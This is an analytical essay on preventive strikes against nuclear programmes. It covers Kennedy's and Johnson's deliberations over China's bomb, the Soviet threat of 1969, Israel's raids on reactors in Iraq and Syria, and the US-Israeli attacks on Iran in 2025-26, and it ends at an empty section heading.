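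In April 1963, the Joint Chiefs had advised that it was unrealistic for the United States to use open force against China without Soviet help, because China might retaliate and the war might grow. They thought Soviet cooperation could determine whether bombing Chinese nuclear sites led to escalation or made China give in quickly, but they doubted that the Soviet Union would agree.

In July 1963 Kennedy instructed his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested, and said that a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained". He may have kept some doubts to himself. Burr and Richelson point out that conspiring with the United States against a fellow communist state would have badly damaged his standing in the communist movement if word had leaked.

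Kennedy then discussed a commando raid with General Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler, and asked whether 300 to 500 men could really fly to sites so deep inside China without being shot down. He did not want another Bay of Pigs, the failed landing in Cuba in 1961. In December, after Kennedy's assassination, the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for a conventional air attack, but it required many flights.

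McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and then Lyndon Johnson, later dismissed all this as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". The documents show that he was wrong about the planning, but they don't establish whether Kennedy would have ordered an attack. Some historians doubt that Kennedy had any definite action in mind.

### The staff study and Johnson's decision

While Kennedy was looking for ways to attack, Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, was studying how much a Chinese bomb would matter. He concluded in October 1963 that it would not "alter the real relations of power" among the major states. American forces could devastate China, which could not do the same to the United States, so he thought Chinese leaders would be unlikely to use nuclear weapons first unless China was under serious attack. He expected them to want the bomb mainly as a deterrent.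 The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes his judgement that even Chinese intercontinental missiles would not remove the "basic asymmetry".

Johnson worried that a test would make China's neighbours more willing to accommodate it and tempt India to build its own bomb. He also expected China to keep probing its borders and supporting revolutionary wars, as it was already doing even without a bomb. An attack on its nuclear sites would not have made the Chinese government less revolutionary.

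In April 1964 Johnson finished a second study, on attacking China's nuclear programme. An attack might remove India's immediate reason to build a bomb, and possibly Japan's, but American intelligence might have missed some of the sites. Even a successful attack might gain only four or five years, after which China would probably rebuild underground. China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and it could portray the attack as a racist effort to keep non-white countries weak. Johnson thought the bomb was not significant enough to justify these risks unless China first committed major aggression. In his covering memo to the White House, *The Bases for Direct Action Against Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities*, Rostow (1964) described the paper as the broad consensus of the agencies that had discussed it.

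The intelligence was even weaker than Johnson realized. American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium from a reactor they believed they had found at Baotou. In fact it used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou. Johnson called that plant "incomplete and possibly incompleteable", but it had been producing weapons-grade material since January 1964. A raid on Baotou alone would have left the Lanzhou plant intact.

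George Rathjens, an official at the disarmament agency, disputed the study. He argued that the United States would suffer far more than China from losing its two or three largest cities, so even a small Chinese force would matter a great deal. The Pentagon's international security office forecast that by 1980 any serious conflict with China might kill 100 million Americans. Both critics looked further ahead than Johnson, as preventive logic requires, but the Pentagon office assumed that Chinese forces would grow much faster than they did. In the early 1980s, China had no more than a handful of missiles that could reach most of the United States.

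On 15 September 1964, when a Chinese test looked close, Bundy, the secretaries of state and defence and the director of central intelligence agreed at lunch that it was better to let China test than to attack unprovoked and alone. They would consider attacking the sites only if fighting with China broke out for some other reason, and they proposed approaching the Soviet Union again. President Johnson approved their recommendations that day. Ten days later Bundy raised the matter with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who took a Chinese nuclear capability for granted and said it had no importance against the Soviet Union or the United States. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October.

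### Why Kennedy and Johnson judged differently

The political scientist Rachel Whitlark attributes the contrast between the two presidents to beliefs they already held. According to a review published by the Carnegie Endowment (2018), she argues that Kennedy considered a range of military options because he was deeply pessimistic about the spread of nuclear weapons, while Johnson ruled out the same options because he was more optimistic. A leader confident of managing a nuclear-armed enemy may not even ask for plans to attack it. Whitlark's later book, according to Georgia Tech, extends the comparison to three more American presidents and several Israeli prime ministers.

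The two presidents, however, faced somewhat different facts. Kennedy never saw Robert Johnson's study of what a Chinese bomb would mean, but a short summary of it reached President Johnson. By September 1964 Khrushchev had already refused to help, and Johnson was campaigning as the candidate of peace and trying to keep the war in Vietnam from drawing in China. The review notes "a few historical anomalies" in Whitlark's account of Johnson. One difficulty is that Johnson approved the last approach to the Soviet Union, which included a possible agreement on preventive military action, so he had not ruled out force altogether.

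Bundy is better evidence for her general point. He served both presidents and knew the State Department's reasoning, but he thought it gave too little weight to the political effects of a Chinese bomb, and he remained attracted to the use of force. Officials who read the same reports thus reached opposite conclusions. They seem to have differed more in how much they feared a nuclear-armed China than in how much they disliked communism.

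Bundy told the CIA in January 1963 that Cuba and the Chinese nuclear programme were the two issues foremost in President Kennedy's mind. The review of Goldstein's book in Christianity Today therefore goes too far in arguing that tension between the United States and China in these years came almost entirely from Chinese support for communist expansion, and that senior officials seldom gave the nuclear programme as a major reason for war. But the reviewer is probably right that Kennedy would have feared the programme less if China had not been promoting revolution.

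### The Soviet threat of 1969

Five years after Dobrynin called the Chinese bomb unimportant, the Soviet government threatened to destroy China's nuclear programme. Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri river in March 1969 and clashed again in Central Asia in August. On 18 August, a Soviet embassy official in Washington asked an American diplomat over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear installations. The official said an attack would remove the nuclear threat for decades and might discredit Mao enough for his opponents in the army and party to take over.

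Nobody knows how serious the threat was. Goldstein argues that Soviet leaders seriously considered a strike and held back only because they feared a long ground war with China. Burr and Richelson leave open whether the Soviet Union meant to carry out the threat. It may have been a way to force China to negotiate, and China did. The two prime ministers met at Beijing airport in September, and border talks began in October.

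Shifting power alone does not explain Soviet policy towards the Chinese bomb. The threat to attack fits that explanation, since both governments were communist and the Soviet Union faced a populous neighbour that had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and was developing missiles. But in the late 1950s the Soviet Union had helped to create this danger by giving China plans and equipment and promising a sample atomic bomb, which it never delivered. A government that cared only about future power would hardly have started that programme in a neighbour with three times its population. Soviet leaders must have believed at first that the Chinese would remain friends.

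Haas would answer that "communist" is too broad a label, because the Soviet and Chinese leaders' principles diverged after 1956. Khrushchev denounced Stalin and spoke of peaceful coexistence with capitalist states, while Mao pursued more radical policies at home and came to regard the Soviet leaders as traitors to the revolution. On this account, the alliance formed because the leaders shared principles and collapsed because they no longer did, so the threat of 1969 fits his theory.

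This is a reasonable answer, and the timing supports it, since the doctrinal quarrel began well before the border fighting. The two sides also disagreed about nuclear war. A 1963 CIA report relayed a Soviet claim that Chinese leaders expected such a war to destroy capitalism and leave Chinese survivors to build a new world. If Soviet leaders believed that, ideology directly raised their estimate of Chinese hostility.

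But the two countries also quarrelled over territory, leadership of the communist movement and how much control the Soviet Union should have in a joint defence. Such disputes may themselves lead leaders to find differences in principle. Haas's study of the alliance ends in 1960, nine years before the threat, so it cannot show how much of the later hostility came from doctrine. Still, the hint that a strike might topple Mao suggests that Soviet leaders objected to his control of the bomb as well as to the bomb itself.

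### The British and French bombs

Britain tested its first bomb in 1952 and France in 1960. No American president is known to have considered bombing either country's nuclear sites, though the United States disliked both programmes at times. It cut off atomic cooperation with Britain in 1946, and in 1962 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, publicly called small independent nuclear forces dangerous. France, like China, refused to sign the test ban treaty of 1963.

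The United States got no further than considering force on paper. After the Chinese test, President Johnson appointed a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, to study how to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Burr and Richelson report that one radical option before the committee called for force against China's nuclear facilities but only a blockade of the Pacific test sites of France, a US ally. The committee rejected this option.

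France and China make a useful comparison because they acquired small nuclear forces within a few years of each other. France was richer and more technically advanced than China, so a president who feared only a rival's future strength would have had reason to worry about France more than American officials did. Bélanger's explanation, that allies do not threaten the United States, fits this difference well. But France was both an ally and a fellow democracy, so the comparison cannot show which of the two mattered. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a State Department analyst, was concerned with whom a Chinese force could threaten, not with China's principles. He argued in 1963 that a modest Chinese force might serve American interests if it could threaten the Soviet Union but not the United States.

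Hostility, from ideology or older quarrels, seems to have determined which programmes leaders considered attacking, but the expected consequences deterred them. The United States first faced the prospect of a Soviet advance across Europe, and later of a war with China that it would have had to fight alone. For the Soviet Union in 1969, the prospect was probably a land war against the most populous country in the world. These cases show that leaders who fear both a power shift and a revolutionary regime may still not attack a country that can make the war long and damaging. They are much weaker evidence about a country whose nuclear programme depends on a single reactor within easy reach of a stronger air force.

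## Israel's strikes on reactors in Iraq and Syria

Israel has twice destroyed a reactor that it believed an enemy would use to make nuclear weapons, first near Baghdad in June 1981 and then in eastern Syria in September 2007. Each strike was a raid on a single site, and neither started a war. Iraq went on to build a larger, secret weapons programme, but there is no sign that Syria rebuilt its reactor.

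### Iraq's reactor and Begin's fears

Iraq first asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, which could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused but agreed in 1975 to supply a 70-megawatt research reactor, later known as Osirak. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly called the purchase the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon, according to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (2005). France delivered about 12 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1980, and by the next summer the reactor was nearly ready to start.

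Israel spent seven years trying to stop the project by other means, as Ford (2004) recounts in *Israel’s Attack on Osiraq*. It lobbied France, Italy and the United States. In April 1979 its agents blew up reactor equipment in a French factory, and they may also have killed three engineers who worked for Iraq.

*Israeli Strike on Iraqi Nuclear Facility* (Lewis, 1981), a cable the American ambassador sent two days after the raid, describes his talks with Prime Minister Menachem Begin. In July 1980 Begin asked President Jimmy Carter to do everything possible to stop further uranium shipments to Iraq. In December Lewis told Begin that the United States had no hard evidence that Iraq intended to build nuclear weapons, although the programme was larger than Iraq seemed to need. Israeli and American experts largely agreed on how far Iraq had got. Begin's decision to attack therefore came less from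 better technical intelligence than from what he thought Saddam Hussein would do with a bomb, and what that would mean for a small country within Iraq's reach.

In its *Statement on the Bombing of the Iraqi Nuclear Facility* (1981), the Israeli government said that Saddam would not hesitate to use atomic bombs on Israeli cities. Begin, who had lost his parents and brother in the Holocaust, said that without the raid "another Holocaust would have happened" (quoted in Berenji, *Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability in the Middle East*, 2025).

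The bargaining example shows why this analogy was so persuasive. The one-in-three threshold for attacking a future nuclear power assumed that a hostile B would only take almost everything in dispute. If B would instead use the weapon, leaving A with a loss of 33, more than three times the value of the whole good, A should attack once the chance that B is hostile exceeds one in twenty. Someone who expects a second Holocaust therefore does not need to be sure of the enemy's intentions to favour an attack. But the same reasoning would justify attacking almost any hostile state with a nuclear programme, and it gives little weight to deterrence, even though most governments already believed that Israel had nuclear weapons.

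Begin was at least partly right about Saddam. Hal Brands and David Palkki studied captured Iraqi records and found that Saddam hoped a bomb would cancel out Israel's nuclear threat and let Arab armies fight a long conventional war for the land Israel had occupied in 1967. This aim was hostile, but it fell well short of annihilating Israel.

### The Israeli opponents and the raid

Several senior Israelis opposed the strike. JTA's *The Unofficial Information Network* reported that the former defence minister Ezer Weizman lobbied cabinet ministers to prevent it. The heads of military intelligence and of Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, pressed Begin to call it off, as did Shimon Peres, the leader of the opposition.

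Opponents of the strike had a good reason to wait. François Mitterrand became president of France in May 1981, and he was friendlier to Israel than his predecessors and wanted tighter controls on nuclear exports. But later that month his foreign minister said that France would honour its existing contracts, which weakened the case for relying on Mitterrand. Begin had already told Lewis that Israel did not intend to rely on promises.

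Begin's main argument for attacking quickly was that the reactor would start in July or September. Once it was running, the government said, bombing it would spread lethal fallout over Baghdad, so no Israeli government could do it. The physicist Richard Wilson, who inspected the ruins in 1982, disputed the danger of fallout. Lewis found the timing argument credible for anyone who accepted Begin's premise that an Iraqi bomb was an unacceptable risk. He also thought Begin may have wanted to warn Syria, which had moved missiles into Lebanon, and that the Israeli election due on 30 June had played some part.

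On 7 June eight F-16s destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes and returned safely. A French technician died, although the Israeli government said it had chosen a Sunday so that foreign experts would be away, and that none had come to harm.

The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. According to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Osirak Air Raid*, President Ronald Reagan had approved a plan to criticise Israel harshly but limit its punishment. The United States delayed deliveries of F-16s for several months. Iraq did not retaliate. Yadlin (2018), in *The Begin Doctrine*, points out that Iraq was at war with Iran, had no border with Israel and had no missiles that could reach it.

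### A secret reactor in Syria

In the summer of 2006, Israeli military intelligence noticed an isolated building near the Euphrates, in Syria's Deir ez-Zor province. The agency's director, Amos Yadlin, who had flown in the 1981 raid on Iraq's reactor, suspected that the building was a reactor. Mossad's director, Meir Dagan, doubted that Syria had the expertise, as Wertman (2022) relates in *When Israel Destroyed Syria’s Nuclear Reactor*. In March 2007, Mossad hacked the computer of the head of Syria's atomic energy commission while he was visiting Vienna. The files showed a near copy of North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, a gas-graphite design of the type that France had refused to sell to Iraq. Syria had hidden the reactor from international inspectors. In 2011, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor.

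Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb the suspected reactor in Syria. Vice-President Dick Cheney was in favour, but the secretaries of state and defence feared a regional war and preferred diplomacy. Bush later wrote that the CIA was confident the building was a reactor but had little confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because the agency could not find the other facilities a bomb would require. In July he declined to attack. Olmert replied that Israel would act alone, and by his account Bush promised not to interfere.

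Israeli leaders agreed that the reactor had to be destroyed but disagreed about when and how. Ehud Barak, who became defence minister in June, complained that one of the army's two plans might leave the reactor standing and the other would probably start a war. He wanted new plans, and argued that Israel could bomb the reactor even after it began operating. His opponents feared that bombing it then would contaminate the Euphrates and endanger millions of people. Some suspected that Barak was hoping Olmert would lose office before the strike, so that Barak could take the credit. Wertman relies heavily on interviews with Olmert and Yadlin, who both wanted to strike quickly, so his account may be unfair to Barak.

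In early September an American journalist asked the Israeli embassy in Washington about a Syrian reactor, and the Israeli government feared losing the element of surprise. The security cabinet approved the strike on 5 September, with one abstention. That night eight aircraft dropped seventeen tons of explosives on the reactor and destroyed it.

Israel did not officially acknowledge the raid until 2018. Syria, unlike Iraq in 1981, bordered Israel, and it had missiles and chemical weapons. Israeli planners expected President Bashar al-Assad to be less likely to retaliate if Israel did not humiliate him publicly. Complaining about the target would also have exposed Syria's breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Syrian government announced that its air defences had driven off Israeli aircraft, and took no further action. Yadlin credits Israel's silence for this, although Assad may have held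 back because he expected to lose a war.

### Why Israel feared these reactors

The timing and targets of both strikes fit the power-shift explanation. Israel attacked shortly before each reactor was due to start and did not attack either country's conventional forces.

Whether Israel saw a state as an enemy mattered as well as that state's strength. The Begin doctrine exists in two versions. Ford quotes Begin as saying that Israel would not tolerate any nuclear weapons in the region, which would apply whoever governed. In the statement of June 1981, Israel promised only to stop "an enemy" from developing weapons of mass destruction against it. Israel's behaviour matches the narrower version, since it did not treat the Shah's nuclear programme as a threat.

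Israeli leaders seem to have judged who was an enemy mainly from past wars and threats. Iraq had sent troops against Israel in 1948 and 1973 and had never signed an armistice. Syria had fought Israel in 1948, 1967, 1973 and 1982. The Ba'ath parties' Arab nationalism had no appeal to Israel's Jewish majority, so fear that the ideology would spread to Israel cannot explain either strike.

Syria is the clearer case, because Israel knew Assad's government well and was prepared to negotiate with it. In May 2008, eight months after the raid, the two governments announced indirect peace talks through Turkey. If Israel had feared Ba'athist ideology itself, it would have had little reason to seek a settlement that left Assad in power. Olmert worried that nobody could predict how Assad would behave with a bomb.

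Ideology may still have contributed indirectly. Arab nationalist doctrine rejected Israel, and this rejection helped cause the wars that made Israelis so sure that Iraq and Syria were hostile.

### Did the 1981 raid slow Iraq down?

Many American officials came to regard the raid as a success. Cheney, as defence secretary during the Gulf War of 1991, thanked the Israelis for making his job easier. Reiter argues that this view is wrong, mainly because Osirak was a poor source of plutonium. The CIA estimated that it could have made about 1 kilogram a year, the Iraqis 2, the French 4 and the Israelis 8. Even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms.

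Iraq would also have had to hide plutonium production from French technicians, who were at the site continuously, and from IAEA inspectors, who were to visit at least monthly. Making enough plutonium for one bomb would have required about 1,200 movements of heavy, highly radioactive rods. It would have used extra fuel, which France would have noticed and could have stopped supplying. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) reports that declassified American documents suggest the European suppliers had already secretly contained Iraq's ambitions.

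Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, thought Iraq could evade inspection. Iraq had kept inspectors out for several months after Iranian aircraft bombed the site in 1980. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed throughout and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. This reply is persuasive about the technical obstacles, but the safeguard depended on France being willing to lose a valuable customer. Begin had some reason to doubt that it was, because France had shipped weapons-grade fuel despite Israel's objections.

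After the raid Saddam freed the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him to build a weapon in secret. By Reiter's figures, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* gives a smaller, tenfold increase in both staff and funding. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the weapons work continued elsewhere.

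Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, concludes from Iraqi sources that the raid triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. In a Belfer Center policy brief the same year, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, she writes that Osirak was meant to develop the expertise to run a better reactor hidden from inspectors. Reiter, however, writes that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb. His source is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist whom former colleagues accused of exaggerating his role. Saddam probably wanted a bomb before the raid but did not yet have an organised programme to build one.

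Jeremy Tamsett offers the best defence of the raid. He argues that it forced Iraq to give up plutonium and enrich uranium instead, which proved very difficult. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that the new route was harder and slower. Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005) quotes the Iraq Survey Group as reporting that losing Osirak, and failing to replace it, had compelled Iraq to pursue secret enrichment. Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. By August 1990 it had one working centrifuge (a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas) and plans for 1,000 more. Jafar expected to have enough material for one bomb by 1993 or 1994.

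Tamsett assumed that Osirak could have produced 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, three times the Israeli estimate. A more realistic figure makes it hard to believe that Iraq would have had a bomb by 1991 if Israel had left the reactor alone. Whichever material they used, Iraqi engineers still had to solve other problems, such as making the explosive lenses that compress a bomb's core.

Ford estimates that the raid gained Israel at least five to ten years, and Yadlin adds that later events kept both Iraq and Syria from rebuilding. But the 1991 war, which Saddam brought on by invading Kuwait, stopped Iraq's secret programme. The raid itself probably gained Israel little time, and it left Iraq with a more determined programme that inspectors could not see. It is less certain that Saddam would have stayed content with Osirak without the raid, since he might have started a secret programme later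 with scientists whom the reactor had helped to train.

### Why Syria did not rebuild

The case for the 2007 strike is stronger. The reactor was better suited to making plutonium, no inspectors were watching it, and Syria made no known attempt to replace it in the three and a half years before its civil war began. The war then left the government without the money or security to try.

Yadlin also argues that the Islamic State, the jihadist group that later captured the area, might have obtained nuclear material if the reactor had survived. Preventing that was a real benefit of the strike, but nobody foresaw it in 2007, so it cannot be used to judge whether the decision was sound at the time.

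Braut-Hegghammer's brief suggests that the outcomes differed because the programmes were at different stages. A state at an early stage may find it too costly to start again and may struggle to find another supplier. A state that has already mastered much of the technology can rebuild faster, and its scientists and officials have more reason to. Syria had depended on North Korea for its design, and the raid exposed that connection. But the stage of development is only part of the explanation, because Iraq was not very advanced in 1981 either. Iraq also had oil money, was at war with Iran, and had a ruler who responded to the raid by spending much more on the programme.

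### When a limited strike can stop a power shift

The political scientist Steven Lobell asks why Israel attacked only the reactors when it feared Iraqi and Syrian power more generally. His answer is fungibility, or how easily and quickly a state can turn a resource into usable military strength. Money is highly fungible because it can buy almost any weapon. A half-built reactor can help its owner in only a few ways, and only after years of further work.

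Lobell argues that if a rival's growing power rests on a resource of low fungibility, a state can delay the power shift by destroying that resource. If the rival's resources are highly fungible, destroying one achieves little, because the rival can use others instead. A state that wants to stop the shift by force then has a strong motive for a wider war against the rival's economy, army and territory, including parts that pose no immediate threat.

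Both Israeli decisions fit this argument. In each case the prospect of a bomb seemed to depend on a single foreign-designed reactor, and Israeli leaders felt little pressure to attack more widely. But Israel had other reasons to keep its attacks limited. It could not have conquered Iraq, hundreds of miles away, and after a costly war in Lebanon in 2006 it badly wanted to avoid another with Syria. It would probably have chosen limited raids even if its enemies' resources had been more fungible. A better test would be a state capable of both a limited raid and a full invasion, such as the United States when it chose to invade Iraq in 2003.

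The Osirak reactor had few uses, but the scientists and oil revenue behind it could be put to many others, and within a few years of the Israeli strike Saddam had moved them into uranium enrichment. Iraq's nuclear effort proved much easier to redirect over ten years than it had looked in June 1981. Syria had less money and expertise to redirect, so destroying its reactor removed most of its nuclear capability. Whether a limited strike can stop a power shift therefore depends on both what it destroys and how the target can use its remaining people and money.

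A state that enriches uranium can spread its centrifuges over several sites and bury them, which is much harder to do with a reactor. Yadlin, who took part in both strikes and defends them, warns that they may not be a model for future strikes.

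## The attacks on Iran since 2025

Iran had taken both precautions. It enriched uranium in underground halls at Natanz and inside a mountain at Fordow, and stored much of it in tunnels near Isfahan. Israel and the United States bombed all three sites in June 2025, and went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. By late November 2026 they had reached no settlement with Iran, and international inspectors did not know where its most highly enriched uranium was.

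### Sabotage before open attack

For about fifteen years before June 2025, Israel, apparently with American help at times, tried covertly to slow Iran's nuclear programme. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, made centrifuges at Natanz spin at damaging speeds while their operators saw normal readings. It probably wrecked about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges there. Most researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has admitted making it. Assassins killed several Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012, and Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Israel regarded as the head of Iran's past weapons work, in November 2020.

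Sabotage can make sense for a government that does not think its rival hostile enough to justify a war. The attacker loses little by it, and because the attacker can deny it, the target is under less pressure to retaliate. Sabotage also slows the shift in power, and in Powell's model a slower shift makes bargaining less likely to fail. The delay may have helped diplomats reach the 2015 agreement, in which Iran accepted a limit of 3.67 per cent on uranium enrichment.

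Iran sometimes responded to sabotage by enriching further. Within days of Fakhrizadeh's death, its parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20 per cent. Two days after an explosion at Natanz in April 2021, the government announced it would enrich to 60 per cent. Sabotage was only part of the reason, since the United States had left the 2015 agreement in 2018 and Iran had been breaking the agreement's limits since 2019.

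### Twelve days in June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations for the first time since 2005. Iran told the agency the same day about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that day. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that inspectors have never seen the plant.

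Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* describes Israel's attacks on nuclear sites, nuclear scientists and senior military commanders. Israel also struck Iran's missile forces. On 22 June American bombers hit Fordow and Natanz with heavy penetrating bombs that Israel did not have, and an American submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. The attacks ended on 24 June. That day, in *Historic Victory Achieved in 12 Days of Operation Rising Lion*, Netanyahu (2025) claimed that Israel had removed the threats of annihilation by nuclear weapons and by 20,000 ballistic missiles.

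American officials disagreed about the damage. President Donald Trump said the enrichment sites had been "completely and totally obliterated". Croucher (2026), in *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt*, reports that a leaked Defense Intelligence Agency assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at a few months, and that the Pentagon later settled on one to two years. The first estimate was preliminary, and the officials who gave the second had a reason to defend the operation.

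### The war that began in February 2026

In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed on a process for resuming inspections at the bombed sites, but Iran never carried it out. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iran formally ended the agreement in November after the agency's board passed another resolution criticising it. The return of UN sanctions that autumn weakened Iran's currency, which collapsed in December. Protests followed, and security forces killed thousands of people. While American envoys negotiated with Iran over its nuclear programme, the United States assembled its largest force in the region since 2003.

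On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel launched hundreds of air strikes across Iran and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In an address that day, Trump promised to destroy Iran's missiles and navy, stop its allied armed groups from attacking American forces, and keep it from getting a nuclear weapon. He also told Iranians to take over their government once the bombing stopped. Fortune's *Trump urges Iranians to ‘take over your government’* (2026) prints the full address.

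Iran's clerics chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba to succeed him. Iran fired on Israel, American bases and the Gulf states. Its drones hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf states (Balents, 2026, *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready*). Iran also largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's traded oil and natural gas had passed.

A ceasefire began on 8 April. In June the two presidents signed a memorandum that opened 60 days of talks on sanctions, the strait and Iran's nuclear programme, according to *US envoys had 'positive' discussions in Qatar on Iran* (Gungor, 2026). The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July. Estimates of deaths in Iran range from about 3,400 to 7,650, and 23 American service members have died. On 26 November Trump said victory was "at hand". Iran's foreign minister said Qatar and Pakistan were still mediating, according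 to *US could hit Iran's Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site if strikes resume* (Rai, 2026).

### How close Iran was to a weapon

On 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, 32.3 kilograms more than in May, according to a confidential IAEA document cited by Euronews (2025). Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Bombs normally use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent.

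Uranium enriched to 60 per cent is much closer to weapons grade, about 90 per cent, than it sounds. A thousand atoms of natural uranium include about seven of uranium-235. If none of those seven are lost, reaching 60 per cent means removing about 988 of the other 993 atoms. Reaching 90 per cent then means removing only about four more.

The IAEA calculated that the uranium stock would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further, according to The Express Tribune (2026). At that spring's rate, Iran was adding enough for another weapon about every five weeks. After enriching the uranium, Iran would still have had to turn it into metal and build a working device.

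Estimates of how soon Iran could build a nuclear weapon depended partly on whether it had decided to build one. In *Operation Rising Lion*, his announcement of the attack, Netanyahu (2025) said that Iran had recently taken unprecedented steps to turn the uranium into a weapon and could have one within a year, perhaps within months. But in March, Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, had told the Senate that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that Khamenei had not reauthorised the weapons programme he had suspended in 2003.

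Both could have been right about the uranium, since a government can shorten the time it needs for a bomb without deciding to build one. Israel has not published enough evidence for outsiders to judge its claim about the recent steps. The uranium stock alone gave Israel a serious reason to fear a sudden shift in power, but it did not show that Iran was about to use a weapon, or even that it had decided to build one.

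Netanyahu also feared Iran's conventional missiles. He said Iran had fired 300 ballistic missiles at Israel in 2024 and was preparing to make tens of thousands within three years. In 2026 Trump warned of missiles that could soon reach the United States, although American intelligence had estimated that Iran would need until 2035 to build them.

### Iran's temporary weakness

By the summer of 2025 Iran was also less able to defend itself or retaliate. Israeli aircraft had destroyed much of its long-range air defence in October 2024. That autumn Israel had also killed Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of Hezbollah, the Lebanese movement whose rockets were Iran's main means of retaliating against an Israeli attack. In December the Syrian government fell, which cut Hezbollah's main supply route. Netanyahu later said that in November 2024, soon after Nasrallah's death, he had ordered preparations for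 an attack on Iran's nuclear programme.

In the bargaining example, if B will soon have a nuclear weapon, A does better to attack once it thinks the chance that B is hostile exceeds one in three. If A's chance of winning rises from 70 to 80 per cent for this year only, attacking now is worth 6 instead of 5, and the threshold falls to one in six. A rival's temporary weakness can therefore lead to an attack even if the attacker has learned nothing new about the rival's intentions.

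### Whether Iran could be deterred

Netanyahu argued on 13 June that Iran's leaders had called for Israel's destruction for decades and that Israel should believe them. He had earlier called them a "messianic apocalyptic cult" (quoted in *After Prevention*, The National Interest, 2011). If such leaders would accept the ruin of their own country to destroy Israel, the threat of retaliation could not deter them from using a nuclear bomb. Netanyahu also said that Iran planned to give nuclear weapons to the armed groups it supported.

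Iran's behaviour has usually been more cautious than this argument implies. *After Prevention* points out that Iran withheld chemical weapons from Hezbollah, apparently to avoid a direct confrontation with the United States. Ayatollah Khomeini accepted a ceasefire with Iraq in 1988 although he had vowed to fight on. After the United States killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in January 2020, Iran warned Iraq before firing missiles at a base that housed American troops. It also gave warning before firing on an American base in Qatar in June 2025.

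A hostile government may be cautious only because it is weak, and Iran did arm groups that attacked Israel. Iran's record is strong evidence that its rulers would not accept their country's destruction. It is weaker evidence against the more ordinary fear that a bomb would let Iran support those groups more boldly, because its enemies would hesitate to retaliate. That fear alone was enough for Israel to see an Iranian bomb as a large shift in power.

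Iran's hostility to Israel owes more to ideology than Iraq's or Syria's did. Iran and Israel have no common border or territorial dispute, and they cooperated until the revolution of 1979. The new Iranian government made opposition to Israel one of its principles and armed Israel's enemies, which gave Israelis practical reasons to fear it as well. Fear that Iran's ideology would spread to Israel or the United States played no part, since its form of government has almost no appeal in either country.

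### What changed before each attack

Iran's ideology had changed little for decades, so it cannot explain why Israel attacked in June 2025 rather than earlier. By then, Iran's uranium stock had grown, its defences and allies had weakened, and Trump's 60-day deadline for nuclear talks had just passed. These changes fit the power-shift explanation if it includes temporary shifts in the attacker's favour.

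The timing of the second war fits that explanation less well. By early 2026 Iranian officials were saying that the damage to Natanz and Fordow had stopped enrichment. Trump said that Iran had tried to rebuild its programme, but the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council on 28 October 2026 that the agency had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair any damaged facility (quoted in La Nouvelle Tribune, *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA*, 2026). His statement suggests that Iran was further from a bomb in February 2026 than in June 2025, though it does not rule out work elsewhere.

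The Iranian government was also weaker at home than it had been in June, which gave anyone who had long wanted to remove the regime a rare opportunity. The killing of protesters gave Trump another reason to attack, and the unrest may have made him think the regime would fall if he did.

Uncertainty about Iran's enriched uranium is a better argument that the second war was also about the nuclear programme. The day before the war began, the IAEA reported that it could give no information on the "size, composition or whereabouts" of the uranium, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. In Bas and Coe's model, a watching state can grow more suspicious simply because it receives no news. Before June 2025, inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost daily. The first attack led Iran to bar them from the bombed sites, which removed information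 that might have delayed the second attack.

### Facilities, missiles and leaders

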